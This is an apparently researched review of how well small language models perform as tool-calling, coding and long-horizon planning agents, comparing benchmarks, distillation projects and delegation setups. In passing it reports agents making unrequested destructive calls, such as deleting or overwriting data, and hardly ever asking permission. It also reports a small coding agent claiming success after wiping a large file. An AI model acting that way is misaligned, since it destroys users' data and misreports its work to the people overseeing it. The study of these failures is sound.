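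The last result may be due more to the prompt than to planning. The planning prompt included an instruction not to call any tools yet. Ministral 3 8B followed it, wrote out a plan and an answer in prose, and never started the execution phase. Harnesses commonly treat a reply without a tool call as the end of the run, so instructing an agent to delay its tool calls risks ending the run early. A harness that collected the plan separately and then prompted for the first call might get a different result, but Karmakar and Chatterjee did not test one.

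### Size, generation and format

Some smaller models outscored larger ones. Nemotron 3 Nano, with 4 billion parameters, beat every larger open-weight model at merging conflicting sources. Ministral 3 14B, which is not in the table, trailed the 8-billion-parameter version on single calls and in the other five tiers. Qwen3.5 2B beat the older Qwen3 32B on chains (80% to 72%), branching (40% to 36%) and conflicting sources (32% to 9%).

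Size still matters when the training is similar. Within the Qwen3 family, the pass rate on single calls rose with every step up in size, from 44% at 0.6 billion parameters through 69%, 76% and 92% to 96% at 32 billion. So parameter count predicts performance fairly well within one generation of one family but poorly across families, where a newer model can make up for being sixteen times smaller.

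The format of the tool calls can matter more than either. *CAREFUL-Bench* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) tested Phi-4-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, which scored zero because the software meant to extract its tool calls never found one. AgentFloor could have similar problems because it only counts calls that arrive in the field reserved for them, so a correct call written as ordinary text scores nothing. That could explain the collapse of Ministral 3 14B, although Karmakar and Chatterjee say they do not fully understand it. With a small parser for its calls, such a model might be much more capable than its AgentFloor score suggests.

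### How far to trust the scores

AgentFloor's confidence intervals are probably too narrow. Each open-weight model made 125 runs per tier, but these were five repeats of only five tasks in five wordings. The models also ran at temperature 0, which makes repeated runs nearly identical. Most of the pass rates are exact multiples of 4%, as they would be if all five repeats gave the same result. Five other branching tasks could give quite different scores.

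The only frontier model in the comparison is GPT-5, which newer models have since overtaken. Even for GPT-5, the evidence of an advantage over small models is weak. On long plans, it passed 10% of runs, while Ministral 3 8B passed 16%. Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend keeping large models for long plans because Gemma 4 26B, the model they compared with GPT-5 throughout, passed none. At these pass rates, none of the three models would be much use for long plans.

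The paper also does not state the models' precision. The open-weight models ran through Ollama, where the default download for *qwen3:8b* is a 4-bit file (5.2 GB for 8.19 billion parameters, or about 5.1 bits per weight). The model names in the paper match Ollama's default tags, so most of the results probably describe quantized models. They are therefore a good indication of what a laptop owner would get, but they don't separate any tool errors caused by quantization from those the unquantized models would also make.

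### Function-calling leaderboards

*The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, by Patil et al., describes the usual benchmark for tool calls. Its single-turn tests compare the structure of a model's call with a reference answer. Its multi-turn tests run the calls on simulated services, such as a file system or a travel agency, and check the resulting state. Version 4 of BFCL combines these with other tests, including web search and memory, in one overall score.

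The 2026 model card for XHToken's *Spark-X2.5-4B* collects recent scores for small models. XHToken measured some itself and took the others from the models' developers, so none is an official leaderboard entry.

| Model | BFCL v4 overall | τ²-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Spark-X2.5 1.7B | 46.9 | 65.3 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 43.6 | 48.8 |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 30.2 | 24.5 |
| Spark-X2.5 4B | 65.1 | 75.1 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 50.3 | 79.9 |
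| Gemma 4 E4B | 36.9 | 42.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.1 | 79.1 |

These scores have risen quickly. Qwen reports that Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model from its previous generation, scored 49.7 on BFCL v4 and 57.4 on τ²-bench. The new 4-billion-parameter model matches it on BFCL and scores far higher on τ²-bench, which tests customer service. However, when XHToken tested the same small model on τ³-bench, a newer benchmark in the series, it scored 6.7, while XHToken's own 4-billion-parameter model scored 30.4. The newer tasks may be harder, or Qwen's training may have included a lot of material resembling the older ones. XHToken also has an interest in the comparison, since one of the models is its own.

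An overall score also averages very different abilities. In *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), the untrained base model got 88.0% on one set of single-turn prompts and 21.9% on multi-turn conversations. Larger models also do worse on multi-turn conversations. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (2026) lists Qwen3 32B at about 96% on simple Python calls and between 33.5% and 63.5% on the four kinds of multi-turn conversation. In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais (2026) found the same pattern across 27 papers on agent failures: choosing a tool in a single turn has improved greatly, but agents that do the parts of a task well do not reliably finish it.

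High single-turn scores are also easier to get than they look. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) points out that the functions in its BFCL tests simply return the arguments they receive. These tests therefore check whether the model wrote the arguments correctly, but not whether it could have used the result.

### Good scores and careless calls

Kovalenko and Redchych ran the four kinds of multi-turn conversation with 11 open-weight models at BF16 precision and two hosted Claude models. They also rescored the runs with a stricter rule, under which a conversation failed if the agent made a destructive call that the task did not require or repeated a change that should have happened once. They counted a call as destructive if it deleted or overwrote data, reached other people, moved money or acted on something physical.

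| Multi-turn conversations passed (%) | Official score | Stricter score |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| xLAM-2 3B | 58.1 | 48.4 |
| Qwen3 4B (2507 version) | 21.9 | 19.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 41.4 | 36.1 |
| Llama-xLAM-2 8B | 70.1 | 53.6 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 49.1 | 43.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 64.9 | 59.1 |

The xLAM models are trained specifically for function calling. The 3-billion-parameter version scored higher than Qwen3 8B, and the 8-billion version beat Claude Sonnet 5.5 on the official score. Specialized training can therefore make a small model competitive with larger ones on this kind of task. But the 8-billion version's score fell 16.5 points under the stricter rule, which put it behind Sonnet.

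Many of its unrequested calls came in conversations where the function it needed was missing. It should have stopped and reported the problem, but it often called a destructive function instead (104 times in 200 conversations). Further distillation can help models handle missing functions. *PROOF-Gen* (2026) used it to raise Gemma 4 E4B's score on these tasks from 0% to 15.6% and Qwen3 4B's from 11.7% to 31.7%, though the Qwen model got worse at long conversations.

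BFCL also doesn't reward asking before acting. Its simulated user follows a fixed script and never answers questions, so an agent that asks permission to delete a file fails that turn. When Kovalenko and Redchych added a user who does answer, Claude Haiku 5.5 gained 4.4 points, but the xLAM models hardly ever asked anything and scored about the same as before. Qwen3 8B asked more often but didn't gain, and it made the approved call only 11 of the 38 times the user told it to go ahead.

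Almost none of the models' questions were requests for permission. In the 712 conversations that required a destructive call, Haiku completed six with every destructive call approved, Llama-xLAM-2 8B completed one, and the other open-weight models completed none. Labelling each tool as read-only or destructive made no measurable difference to any of the eight models that Kovalenko and Redchych tested with labels. Because a small model probably won't ask for confirmation, someone who runs one as an agent on their own files would be wise to have the harness ask instead.

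### Do most calls need a large model?

*Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues, 2025) argues that developers have agents send requests to large general models out of habit, although most of the requests are fairly simple. It proposes moving an existing agent to small models by recording its calls, finding the ones a small model can handle, and switching those. *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems* (2025), a survey, also recommends small models as the default, with large ones as a fallback for the hardest cases.

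AgentFloor supports this for single calls and, to a lesser extent, for short chains. *Not Every Call Needs a Frontier Model* (Kasnesis, Chatzigeorgiou and colleagues, October 2026) provides a stronger test by applying the procedure to a home-automation system already in use. The system makes five kinds of call: it sorts the user's request, picks a type of action, controls devices, plans automations and writes their code. The researchers tested nine models on 280 cases, running the local ones at 4 bits.

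| Correct (%) | Qwen3.5 4B | Gemma 4 E4B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 26B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the request | 91.7 | 91.7 | 86.1 | 91.7 | 80.6 | 94.4 |
| Pick an action type | 92.9 | 96.4 | 89.3 | 96.4 | 92.9 | 92.9 |
| Control devices | 50.9 | 81.9 | 95.7 | 94.8 | 93.1 | 99.1 |
| Plan an automation | 52.0 | 50.0 | 76.0 | 88.0 | 82.0 | 84.0 |
| Write its code | 38.0 | 80.0 | 84.0 | 80.0 | 94.0 | 100.0 |

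Gemma 4 26B was clearly worse than the hosted models only at writing code. Most of its errors there involved the home-automation framework's own unusual functions, and it did as well as the hosted models on tasks that needed only ordinary Python. The comparison with Sonnet on device control is less settled, because Sonnet was right in all five cases where the two differed.

The costs also support Belcak and colleagues' argument. Device control accounted for 81% of the cost of the hosted calls, because each request includes a list of every device in the building. A 12-billion-parameter local model got 95.7% of device-control requests right, and another type of request needed a large model more.

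Kasnesis and colleagues then had a person judge 46 requests on the live system. With every call hosted, 40 succeeded. With only planning and coding hosted, 39 succeeded, at 28% of the cost. With everything local, 36 succeeded. The drop from 39 to 36 came entirely from requests to set up an automation. These requests need both a plan and code, so a model that is good enough at each call can still be noticeably worse at the task. If errors in the two were independent, the benchmark scores imply that Gemma 4 26B would get both right about 70% of the time and Sonnet 5 about 84%.

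The smaller models also failed in ways that an average score does not show. When a request named a device that the building did not have, Gemma 4 E2B still switched something on or off 87.2% of the time. Qwen3.5 0.8B never made that mistake, but only because it returned the same empty list for every device-control request. Qwen3.5 4B did nothing in response to 72.7% of valid requests, which put it behind the 2B version at device control. Restricting the models to valid device names would not have prevented 53 of the 70 wrong actions, because those were on devices that existed.

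The case looks weaker if "small" means below 10 billion parameters. The local model that matched the hosted ones on four of the five kinds of call has 26 billion parameters and needs at least 16 GB of memory when quantized to 4 bits. The best model below 10 billion, Gemma 4 E4B, could handle the two sorting steps but got about one in five device requests and half of the plans wrong.

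## How much software engineering do small models keep?

Small models can learn to fix bugs when the task is short. After distillation, a model with 4 billion parameters solves about a quarter of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on its first attempt, and the best models with about 30 billion solve around 60%. On longer tasks, small models fall much further behind the largest models, and some small agents still get stuck repeating a single action.

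### From a function to a repository

The models in the home-automation study wrote short programs from a complete description. Repairing a repository, as in the library example, also requires finding the faulty code and testing the change. *SWE-TRACE* (Han, Xie and colleagues, 2026) contrasts such repair with "isolated function completion", the older way of testing code models.

The edit is usually only a few lines, so most of an agent's effort goes into other work. In *OPEN-SWE-TRACES*, Ahmad, Ludwig and colleagues (2026) recorded 207,489 attempts by two large models to resolve real problems in public repositories. Attempts averaged between 58 and 131 turns, depending on the model and the harness.

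### Distilled coding agents

Three projects trained coding agents by imitation and published their methods. Olmedo's *mini-coder* (2025) describes two models small enough for other researchers to train further on a single 80 GB graphics card. LogicStar's *SWE-Star* (2026) describes three larger models. Ahmad and colleagues used their own trajectories to train a mixture-of-experts model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

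| Student | Starting model | Teacher | Training trajectories | Harness | Solved at first attempt (%) | Solved with more attempts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mini-coder 1.7B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 400,000 | mini-swe-agent | 18.6 | 50.4 (100 attempts) |
| mini-coder 4B | Qwen3 4B | Qwen3-Coder 30B | 400,000 | mini-swe-agent | 26.8 | 60.2 (100 attempts) |
| SWE-Star 7B | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Devstral-2-Small 24B | about 100,000 | LogicStar's own | 32.8 | 36.4 (up to 3) |
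| SWE-Star 14B | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Devstral-2-Small 24B | about 100,000 | LogicStar's own | 49.8 | 52.8 (up to 3) |
| SWE-Star 32B | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | Devstral-2-Small 24B | about 100,000 | LogicStar's own | 52.4 | 57.1 (up to 3) |
| Open-SWE-Agent 30B | Qwen3-Coder 30B | MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3.5-122B | 207,489 | SWE-agent | 61.7 | – |

(All scores are for SWE-bench Verified. The Open-SWE-Agent score is the mean of three runs.)

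Olmedo counts a problem as solved if any of 100 attempts passes the hidden tests. LogicStar starts a second or third attempt only when the previous one ended without submitting a fix, so retries raise its score only on problems where the agent had submitted nothing. LogicStar's agents had internet access during the tests, and the real fixes are public, so an agent could in principle have looked one up.

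The 4-billion-parameter mini-coder keeps about four-fifths of its teacher's 33.2% score. It needs far less memory than the teacher but no less arithmetic, because the teacher uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token and the student uses all 4 billion. The largest SWE-Star model is bigger than its teacher, which solved around 60% in LogicStar's offline setup, so only the two smaller versions show how much performance a smaller model keeps. The 14-billion-parameter version kept most of the teacher's score.

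Distillation also widened the range of problems the student could solve, rather than only making it more consistent on those it could already solve. Before training, Qwen3 4B solved 4.0% of problems on the first attempt and 25.1% within 100 attempts. After training, it solved 26.8% and 60.2%. The benchmark uses hidden tests to identify correct attempts. Without such tests, a user would need another way to pick out a correct one from the 100.

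LogicStar also measured how the scores grew with the amount of training data. The 32-billion-parameter model reached about 40% after only 800 trajectories, stalled until roughly 1,600, and then improved slowly up to 100,000. The smaller models followed the same pattern. LogicStar suggests that a student first learns to operate the tools and the harness, and only later gets better at repairing code. If so, learning to repair code takes far more data than learning to use the tools. One training run on 100,000 trajectories took about 4,500 processor-hours on Nvidia H100s, or $18,000 at LogicStar's price of roughly $4 an hour.

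LogicStar trained only on successful runs, while Ahmad and colleagues also kept runs that failed to fix the problem. Adding the failed runs raised the student's score on a multilingual version of the benchmark from 49.6% to 57.1%. This agrees with Yang and colleagues' finding that failed runs have some training value. However, only 65,244 of the runs were successful, and the full set was more than three times that size, so some of the gain may come from more data.

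The rows of the table can't be ranked by score, because the harness affects the score so much. Qwen3-Coder 30B scored 33.2% with mini-swe-agent in Olmedo's comparison, and 50.0% when Ahmad and colleagues ran it with a version of OpenHands, which has more elaborate tools. That difference is larger than the roughly ten points the same model gained from their training. Their student models also lost between 0.7 and 4.6 points when tested in a different harness from the one they were trained in. None of the three projects reports a score for a quantized version.

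### Repairs but not tests

*SWE-Spot* (Peng, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested mini-coder 4B on seven of the repositories that SWE-bench Verified draws on. Besides repairing problems, the agents had to add features, answer questions about the code, and write tests that fail on the faulty code and pass on the corrected code. Each run could last at most 64 steps.

| | Repair (%) | Write a test (%) | Add a feature (%) | Questions (0–100) |
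|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, before distillation | 3.3 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 61.8 |
| mini-coder 4B | 18.8 | 0.6 | 4.6 | 57.3 |
| Qwen3-Coder 30B, its teacher | 16.7 | 11.9 | 3.3 | 65.5 |
| CWM 32B, a coding model from Meta | 22.2 | 17.4 | 4.2 | 73.1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 21.8 | 22.3 | 5.7 | 80.3 |

Mini-coder did slightly better than its teacher at making repairs and adding features under these limits, but it lost almost all of its ability to write tests. Its training problems were all repairs, so it may have learned to produce a fix whatever the request. Its SWE-bench score does not reflect the lost ability to write tests.

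Peng and colleagues argue that small models trained across many projects pick up surface patterns, such as the usual shape of a patch, and lack the capacity to work out an unfamiliar codebase as they go. They instead train a separate model for each repository. The exercises include explaining how parts of the code fit together, filling in missing functions, repairing old bugs and writing tests for them. Trained on 8,000 trajectories from Gemini 2.5 Pro in a single repository, a 4-billion-parameter student solved 19.3% of problems, about the same as mini-coder trained on 400,000 trajectories. To keep the answers out of the training data, they trained only on code from before 2021 and tested on later problems.

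### Why SWE-bench Verified no longer separates models well

Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" and has estimated that 5–10% of its problems contain errors. Its reviewers, Brand and Denain, describe the tasks as simple bug fixes in familiar open-source projects and say there is a high risk that models have seen the answers. According to OpenAI, the best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. *Delegent* (Gu and Lin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.1-Sol, an OpenAI model, has since solved 46 of a sample of 50 problems. That is 92%, about as high as a score can meaningfully go if Epoch AI's error estimate is right.

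Small models still score well below that ceiling, so it matters less for them than the possibility that they have memorized the published fixes. Passing the automatic grading also doesn't guarantee that a project's maintainers would accept a patch. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI systems, asked four maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects to review patches that had passed, and the maintainers would have rejected many of them.

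### Do the gains carry over to harder tests?

SWE-bench Pro, which OpenAI recommends as a replacement, has 731 longer tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Most of the gain from distillation carries over to Pro, which suggests that students mainly learn skills that aren't specific to Verified. In Ahmad and colleagues' own tests, training raised Qwen3-Coder 30B from 50.0% to 60.2% on Verified in the same harness, and from 28.4% to 36.8% on Pro, where every model scores much lower.

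A Verified score can be a very misleading guide to performance on other benchmarks. Scale-SWE-Agent, also a 30-billion-parameter mixture of experts, was trained on about 71,000 Python-only trajectories. Ahmad and colleagues measured it at 59.2% on Verified, close to their own model, but it failed on most Pro tasks and they could not get a meaningful Pro score. This may be partly due to a mismatch with the harness. On the multilingual benchmark, where it ran properly, it scored 45.2%, compared with 57.1% for Open-SWE-Agent.

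The table puts the small models next to larger ones, including results from DeepSWE, where the reference solutions run to hundreds of lines.

| Solved (%) | Verified | Pro | DeepSWE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder 30B | 51.6 | 28.4 | – |
| Open-SWE-Agent 30B | 61.7 | 36.8 | – |
| MiniMax-M2.5 (teacher) | 80.2 | 55.4 | – |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.0 | 55.6 | – |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 92 | 84 | 58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | – | – | 68 |
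| Qwen3.8 27B, 8-bit | – | – | 17 |
| MiniCPM5 2B | – | – | 0 |

(The first four rows come from Ahmad and colleagues, who took some scores from the models' developers. The rest come from Gu and Lin, who used samples of 50 Verified, 75 Pro and 50 DeepSWE tasks for the hosted models and 30 DeepSWE tasks for the local ones.)

Open-SWE-Agent scores about two-thirds as high as GPT-6.1-Sol on Verified and less than half as high on Pro. On DeepSWE, Qwen3.8 27B, a newer local model, solved 5 of 30 tasks, less than a third of GPT-6.1-Sol's rate. The samples are small and the models differ, but the local models consistently fall further behind as tasks get longer. *Scaling Small Agents Through Strategy Auctions* reports the same pattern, with small agents matching large ones on simple tasks but falling behind as coding and search tasks become more complex.

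Command-line work looks similar. In February 2026, *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* reported that Qwen3 32B solved 3.4% of Terminal-Bench 2.0. A 32-billion-parameter model trained specifically for terminal tasks solved 27.4%, more than the 480-billion-parameter Qwen3-Coder (23.9%). But Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest of the teachers that Yang and colleagues compared, solved 69.4%.

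### Repeating the same action

When a small coding agent fails, it often keeps sending the same command. *SWEnergy* (Tripathy, Harshit and Vaidhyanathan, 2025) tested Gemma 3 4B and Qwen3 1.7B at 16-bit precision on a workstation with a 16 GB graphics card. Each model attempted 50 problems from SWE-bench Verified three times in each of four harnesses, for 150 runs per combination. Neither model had received extra training for this kind of work. Seven of the eight model-harness combinations solved nothing. Qwen3 1.7B in AutoCodeRover, a harness that divides a repair into fixed stages, solved two of the 50 problems on average.

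The loops differed by harness. In AutoCodeRover, the model resubmitted the same failing test script or malformed call because it couldn't produce what the next stage needed, and runs averaged 24 to 27 of the 30 minutes allowed. In SWE-agent, which leaves the order of work to the model, repeated steps filled the 32,000-token context until the model lost track of the task. In OpenHands, agents searched so broadly that the results flooded the context. Some of the shortest runs also failed. With the minimal harness mini-swe-agent, the model sometimes reported success after a destructive edit, such as replacing a 2,000-line file with one invalid line.

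The loops probably arise because each failed call makes the same call more likely to be generated again. After a failure, the text that the model has to continue is almost the same as before, with one more copy of the call and its error message, and each copy makes another more probable. A stronger model can use the error message to work out what to change, but a model that can't do this tends to keep repeating the call.

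Size alone doesn't explain why Tripathy and colleagues' model solved none of its 50 problems in mini-swe-agent. Olmedo's smallest student also started from Qwen3 1.7B, and it solved 18.6% of SWE-bench Verified in the same harness. Tripathy and colleagues set tight limits on time and context, but training probably accounts for most of the difference.

Distillation doesn't entirely prevent looping. On the multilingual benchmark, Open-SWE-Agent got stuck in loops in 5–10% of cases in one of its two harnesses and used up all 250 turns. It scored 48.4% in that harness and 57.1% in the other, so the loops could account for much of the gap.

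The simplest countermeasure is to make the model's choices less predictable. Peng and colleagues raised the temperature, a setting that gives less likely tokens a better chance, and added a small penalty for tokens that had already appeared. Tripathy and colleagues recommend building the safeguard into the harness, which could detect a repeated failure and force the agent to try something else. The harnesses they tested relied on the model to choose sensible calls and passed every call along.

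Han and colleagues work on the training data instead, because even a teacher's successful runs contain repeated file reads and pointless test runs for the student to copy. At each step their teacher proposes several possible actions, such as inspecting a file, making an edit or running a test. A checker that knows the hidden tests and the correct fix then scores each one, roughly as follows:

score = progress on tests + closeness to the faulty code + agreement with the fix + new information − tokens used − repetition

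Each term has its own weight, and the action with the highest score goes into the trajectory. Rerunning an unchanged test suite adds nothing to the first four terms and loses points on the last two, so almost any useful action scores higher. A second pass deletes steps that made no difference. Later training uses the rejected actions as examples of what to avoid.

Yang and colleagues' students did better when the teacher inspected files before changing them. Han and colleagues' approach is compatible with this result because it penalizes repeated inspection but gives credit to an inspection that turns up something new. However, the second pass may delete the habit that helped Yang and colleagues' students, because a check that confirms what the teacher already believed doesn't affect the outcome of that run.

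### Sharing the work with a larger model

A developer can also keep a large model involved and give the small one only part of the job. In *SWE-Router*, for example, a cheap model works on the task for a few turns, and the system then examines the partial trajectory to decide whether an expensive model should take over. The task description alone is a poor basis for this decision, because a typing error and a fault that runs through several modules can produce similar reports. The first few turns might also show whether the agent has begun to repeat itself.

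The opposite arrangement puts the large model in charge and gives the small one the routine work. *Terminus-4B* (Garg, Nitin and Huang, 2026) does this for terminal commands. Test runs and builds can add tens of thousands of tokens to an agent's history. The main agent sends a plain-language request, such as to run the tests and report any failures. A 4-billion-parameter model, whose only tool is the terminal, runs the commands in at most ten turns and returns a summary of no more than a few hundred tokens.

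In one example, the main agent used 2.46 million tokens to add a feature to a C# logging library when it ran the commands itself, and 740,000 with the small model's help.

In training, the model, a version of Qwen3 4B, first imitated frontier models doing the same job in Microsoft's own products. It then practised on about 2,700 requests, making eight attempts at each, while a frontier model graded the attempts against a reference. Half of the reward depended on whether it had run the right commands and avoided mistakes such as inventing results, and half on the quality of its summary, which is all the main agent receives. The imitation stage was necessary, because without it the average reward stayed at about 20, while with it the reward started at 37 and rose above 50.

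Garg and colleagues tested different models as helpers to a main agent, Claude Opus 4.6, on SWE-bench Pro. Terminus-4B reduced the main agent's token use by about 13%, while the untrained version of the same small model increased it by 0.5%. The main agent ran its own command immediately after 27% of the untrained model's reports, presumably because it often needed to redo the work. This fell to 14% with Terminus-4B, but was only 4% when Opus itself was the helper. The larger saving advertised in the paper, up to 30%, comes from the company's internal set of C# problems.

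The share of problems solved stayed near 30% whichever helper the agent had. (Ahmad and colleagues list 52.0% for the older Claude Opus 4.5, so Pro scores also depend on the setup.) The steady share shows that a small helper does no harm, but it is weak evidence of how good the helper is, because the main agent could make up for a bad report. To prevent this, Garg and colleagues took the terminal away from the main agent and ran the C# problems again. The agent still solved between 44% and 48% of them with every helper. But it had to call the untrained model again right after a report 1.51 times per problem, compared with 0.89 times for both Terminus-4B and Opus.

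Gu and Lin gave local models a broader role, with no special training. Their harness, Delegent, runs an unmodified version of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, and adds a relay that sends calls from its helpers to a model on a local graphics card. The frontier model plans the work and writes the fix, and delegates tasks such as searching the code, reproducing a bug or running tests to the helpers.

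| 50 DeepSWE tasks | Solved | Frontier model's cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1-Sol alone | 29 | $2.11 |
| With Qwen3.8 27B | 29 | $0.70 |
| With MiniCPM5 2B | 30 | $0.71 |

MiniCPM5 2B solved none of the 30 DeepSWE tasks it tried alone, but as a helper it saved as much money as a model more than ten times its size. It needed more calls per task, 106 compared with 82. Saving money also meant longer runs, as the median task with the larger helper took 38 minutes instead of 25.

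The division of labour matters more for the weaker helper. The frontier model has instructions to delegate investigation and testing, make the code changes itself, and check any fact the fix depends on. Without these instructions, GPT-6.1-Sol solved 28 tasks with the 27-billion-parameter helper but only 22 with the 2-billion one. The instructions also account for about three-fifths of the cost saving. When GPT-6.1-Sol followed them but used copies of itself as helpers, its cost fell to 60% of the original.

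An untrained 2-billion-parameter model was useful in Delegent, while an untrained 4-billion-parameter model saved nothing in Garg and colleagues' tests on Pro. The baselines explain part of this difference. Delegent's baseline, Claude Code, already delegates to helpers that run on the frontier model. These helpers made up 53% of GPT-6.1-Sol's cost on DeepSWE, so replacing them saved money immediately. Garg and colleagues started from an agent with no helpers. The saving also depends on how the main model works. Claude Opus 5.5 plans before it edits and does less of the routine work, so its cost fell by only 31%.

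## Can small models plan and recover over long tasks?

Small models from 2025 mostly can't plan and recover over long tasks. In a planning benchmark published in June 2026, Qwen3 32B completed fewer than 3% of the tasks and Qwen3 8B completed none. But by November 2026, a newer 27-billion-parameter model was solving 39% of a set of coding tasks that take about 150 tool calls each. These results are hard to reconcile, because simple arithmetic suggests that a small model should almost never get through 150 steps.

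### The arithmetic of compounding errors

If each step succeeds with probability *p* and any mistake makes the whole task fail, an agent completes *n* steps with probability *p*ⁿ. At 95% per step, it completes a 150-step task about once in 2,200 runs.

Repairing mistakes changes this completely. If the agent repairs a share *r* of its mistakes, only the rest are fatal, and the formula becomes

probability of finishing = [1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *r*)]ⁿ

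An agent that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 90% of its mistakes makes a fatal error on 0.5% of steps, so it finishes a 150-step task about 47% of the time.

| Runs of 150 steps completed (%) | No mistakes repaired | Half repaired | Nine in ten repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% of steps correct | 0.05 | 2.2 | 47 |
| 98% of steps correct | 4.8 | 22 | 74 |
| 99% of steps correct | 22 | 47 | 86 |

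*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) rearranges the first formula to find the longest task an agent can complete with a given probability *s*, which is ln *s* ÷ ln *p* steps. For a 50% chance of success, that is about 14 steps at 95% accuracy per step, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. Going from 95% to 99% makes the longest task about five times as long, though a four-point gain looks modest on a benchmark of single calls.

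The formulas assume that steps are independent and that the error rate is the same throughout every run. The second formula also assumes that repairs take no extra steps. Real agents break all of these assumptions, but this doesn't always hurt their performance.

Tasks differ in difficulty, which makes *p*ⁿ too pessimistic. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Suppose an agent makes no mistakes in half of its runs and errs on 10% of steps in the other half. Its average accuracy per step is 95%, but it completes half of its 150-step runs, rather than the one in 2,200 that *p*ⁿ gives.

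Mistakes also come in clusters. In *Capable but Unreliable*, Lee (2026) analysed about 7,000 runs in which 22 frontier models each attempted 108 tasks three times, using everyday and professional software. Lee counted a tool as standard for a task if more than half of the successful runs had used it. After an agent called a non-standard tool, its next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to be non-standard than after a standard call.

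### Carrying out a plan that is given

The error rate can also rise during a run, which makes the formula too optimistic. Sinha and colleagues showed this by giving the model a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of a set of five-letter words. In each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The words served as the plan and the dictionary supplied all the knowledge, so the model only had to repeat the same simple step.

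In a test of Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 27 billion, all run without written reasoning, every model except the two smallest was almost perfect on the first step. But even the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being right after 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, even though the task didn't require more knowledge. Combining the answers from several runs of a smaller model did not produce the same gain.

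To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a mixture of right and wrong ones. Even when all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone does some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. It resembles the loops that small coding agents get stuck in. Models with more than 200 billion parameters performed well with a long, correct history but still did worse after wrong answers.

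Thinking, the written reasoning that newer models produce before each answer, removed the effect of earlier mistakes. Qwen3 models with thinking turned on were as accurate at turn 100 after an entirely wrong history as after a correct one. For models with thinking turned off, removing old turns from the history also helped, but telling them to check their answers didn't fully solve the problem.

The task is much simpler than an agent's usual work, and a real agent could use a program for the addition. Sinha and colleagues say that doing well at it is necessary but not sufficient for long tasks. Their measure of task accuracy also counts a run as failed after one wrong total, even if the model later recovers. *LEAD* (2026) describes a similar pattern in long puzzles and algorithms, where small errors in easy steps add up even when the plan is obvious or given.

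### Finding a path through 1,665 tools

*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tests planning and execution together. Its 327 tasks take place in a simulated retail system with 1,665 tools, each of which turns some kinds of information into others. For example, a tool might take a product and a store and return the stock level. Each task gives the agent some starting information and a question, and the agent has to find a chain of tools that connects them. An agent given a customer's name and asked for the status of a refund might first need to find an order number, which the task doesn't mention. The shortest possible chain for each task is five to nine calls long.

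The agent never sees the full list of tools. It has up to 100 turns, and in each one it can search for tools, call one it has found, or give its answer. It can search forwards, for tools that accept the information it has, or backwards, for tools that return the information it wants. Some of the tools it finds are described as unreliable.

| | Tasks completed (%) | Relevant results (%) | Invalid calls (%) | Turns per task |
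|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.0 | 35 | 6.1 | 25.7 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.9 | 48 | 3.9 | 35.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2.8 | 62 | 10.1 | 12.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.0 | 41 | 18.0 | 21.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 19.0 | 60 | 21.5 | 19.1 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 3.1 | 71 | 51.7 | 10.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.9 | 73 | 6.3 | 22.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 63.1 | 66 | 8.3 | 31.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.1 | 91 | 0.7 | 19.6 |

("Relevant results" is the share of the kinds of information returned by an agent's calls that belong to a solution.)

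Qwen3 32B's score of 2.75% amounts to nine tasks. Qwen3 8B made invalid tool calls about as often as GPT-5.4, so bad tool calls don't explain the Qwen3 models' low scores. The models didn't run out of turns either. Qwen3 32B stopped after an average of 12 turns out of the 100 allowed.

The way they searched is a better explanation. Qwen3 14B searched once for every 11 calls, while Gemini 3.1 Pro searched about three times for every two calls. When Qwen3 14B did search, it looked forwards 14 times as often as backwards. It kept finding tools it could use straight away, without working out what the answer would require. Across the ten models Liu and colleagues tested, those that searched backwards more often completed more tasks.

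### Going off course

Liu and colleagues also examined the failed runs of four of the stronger models. In 72% of GPT-5.4's failures, the agent made some progress, then made a call that didn't help, and never made progress again. When agents made unhelpful calls in failed runs, 78% of the time they had already found a tool that would have moved them forward, but they tended to pick one they had found more recently.

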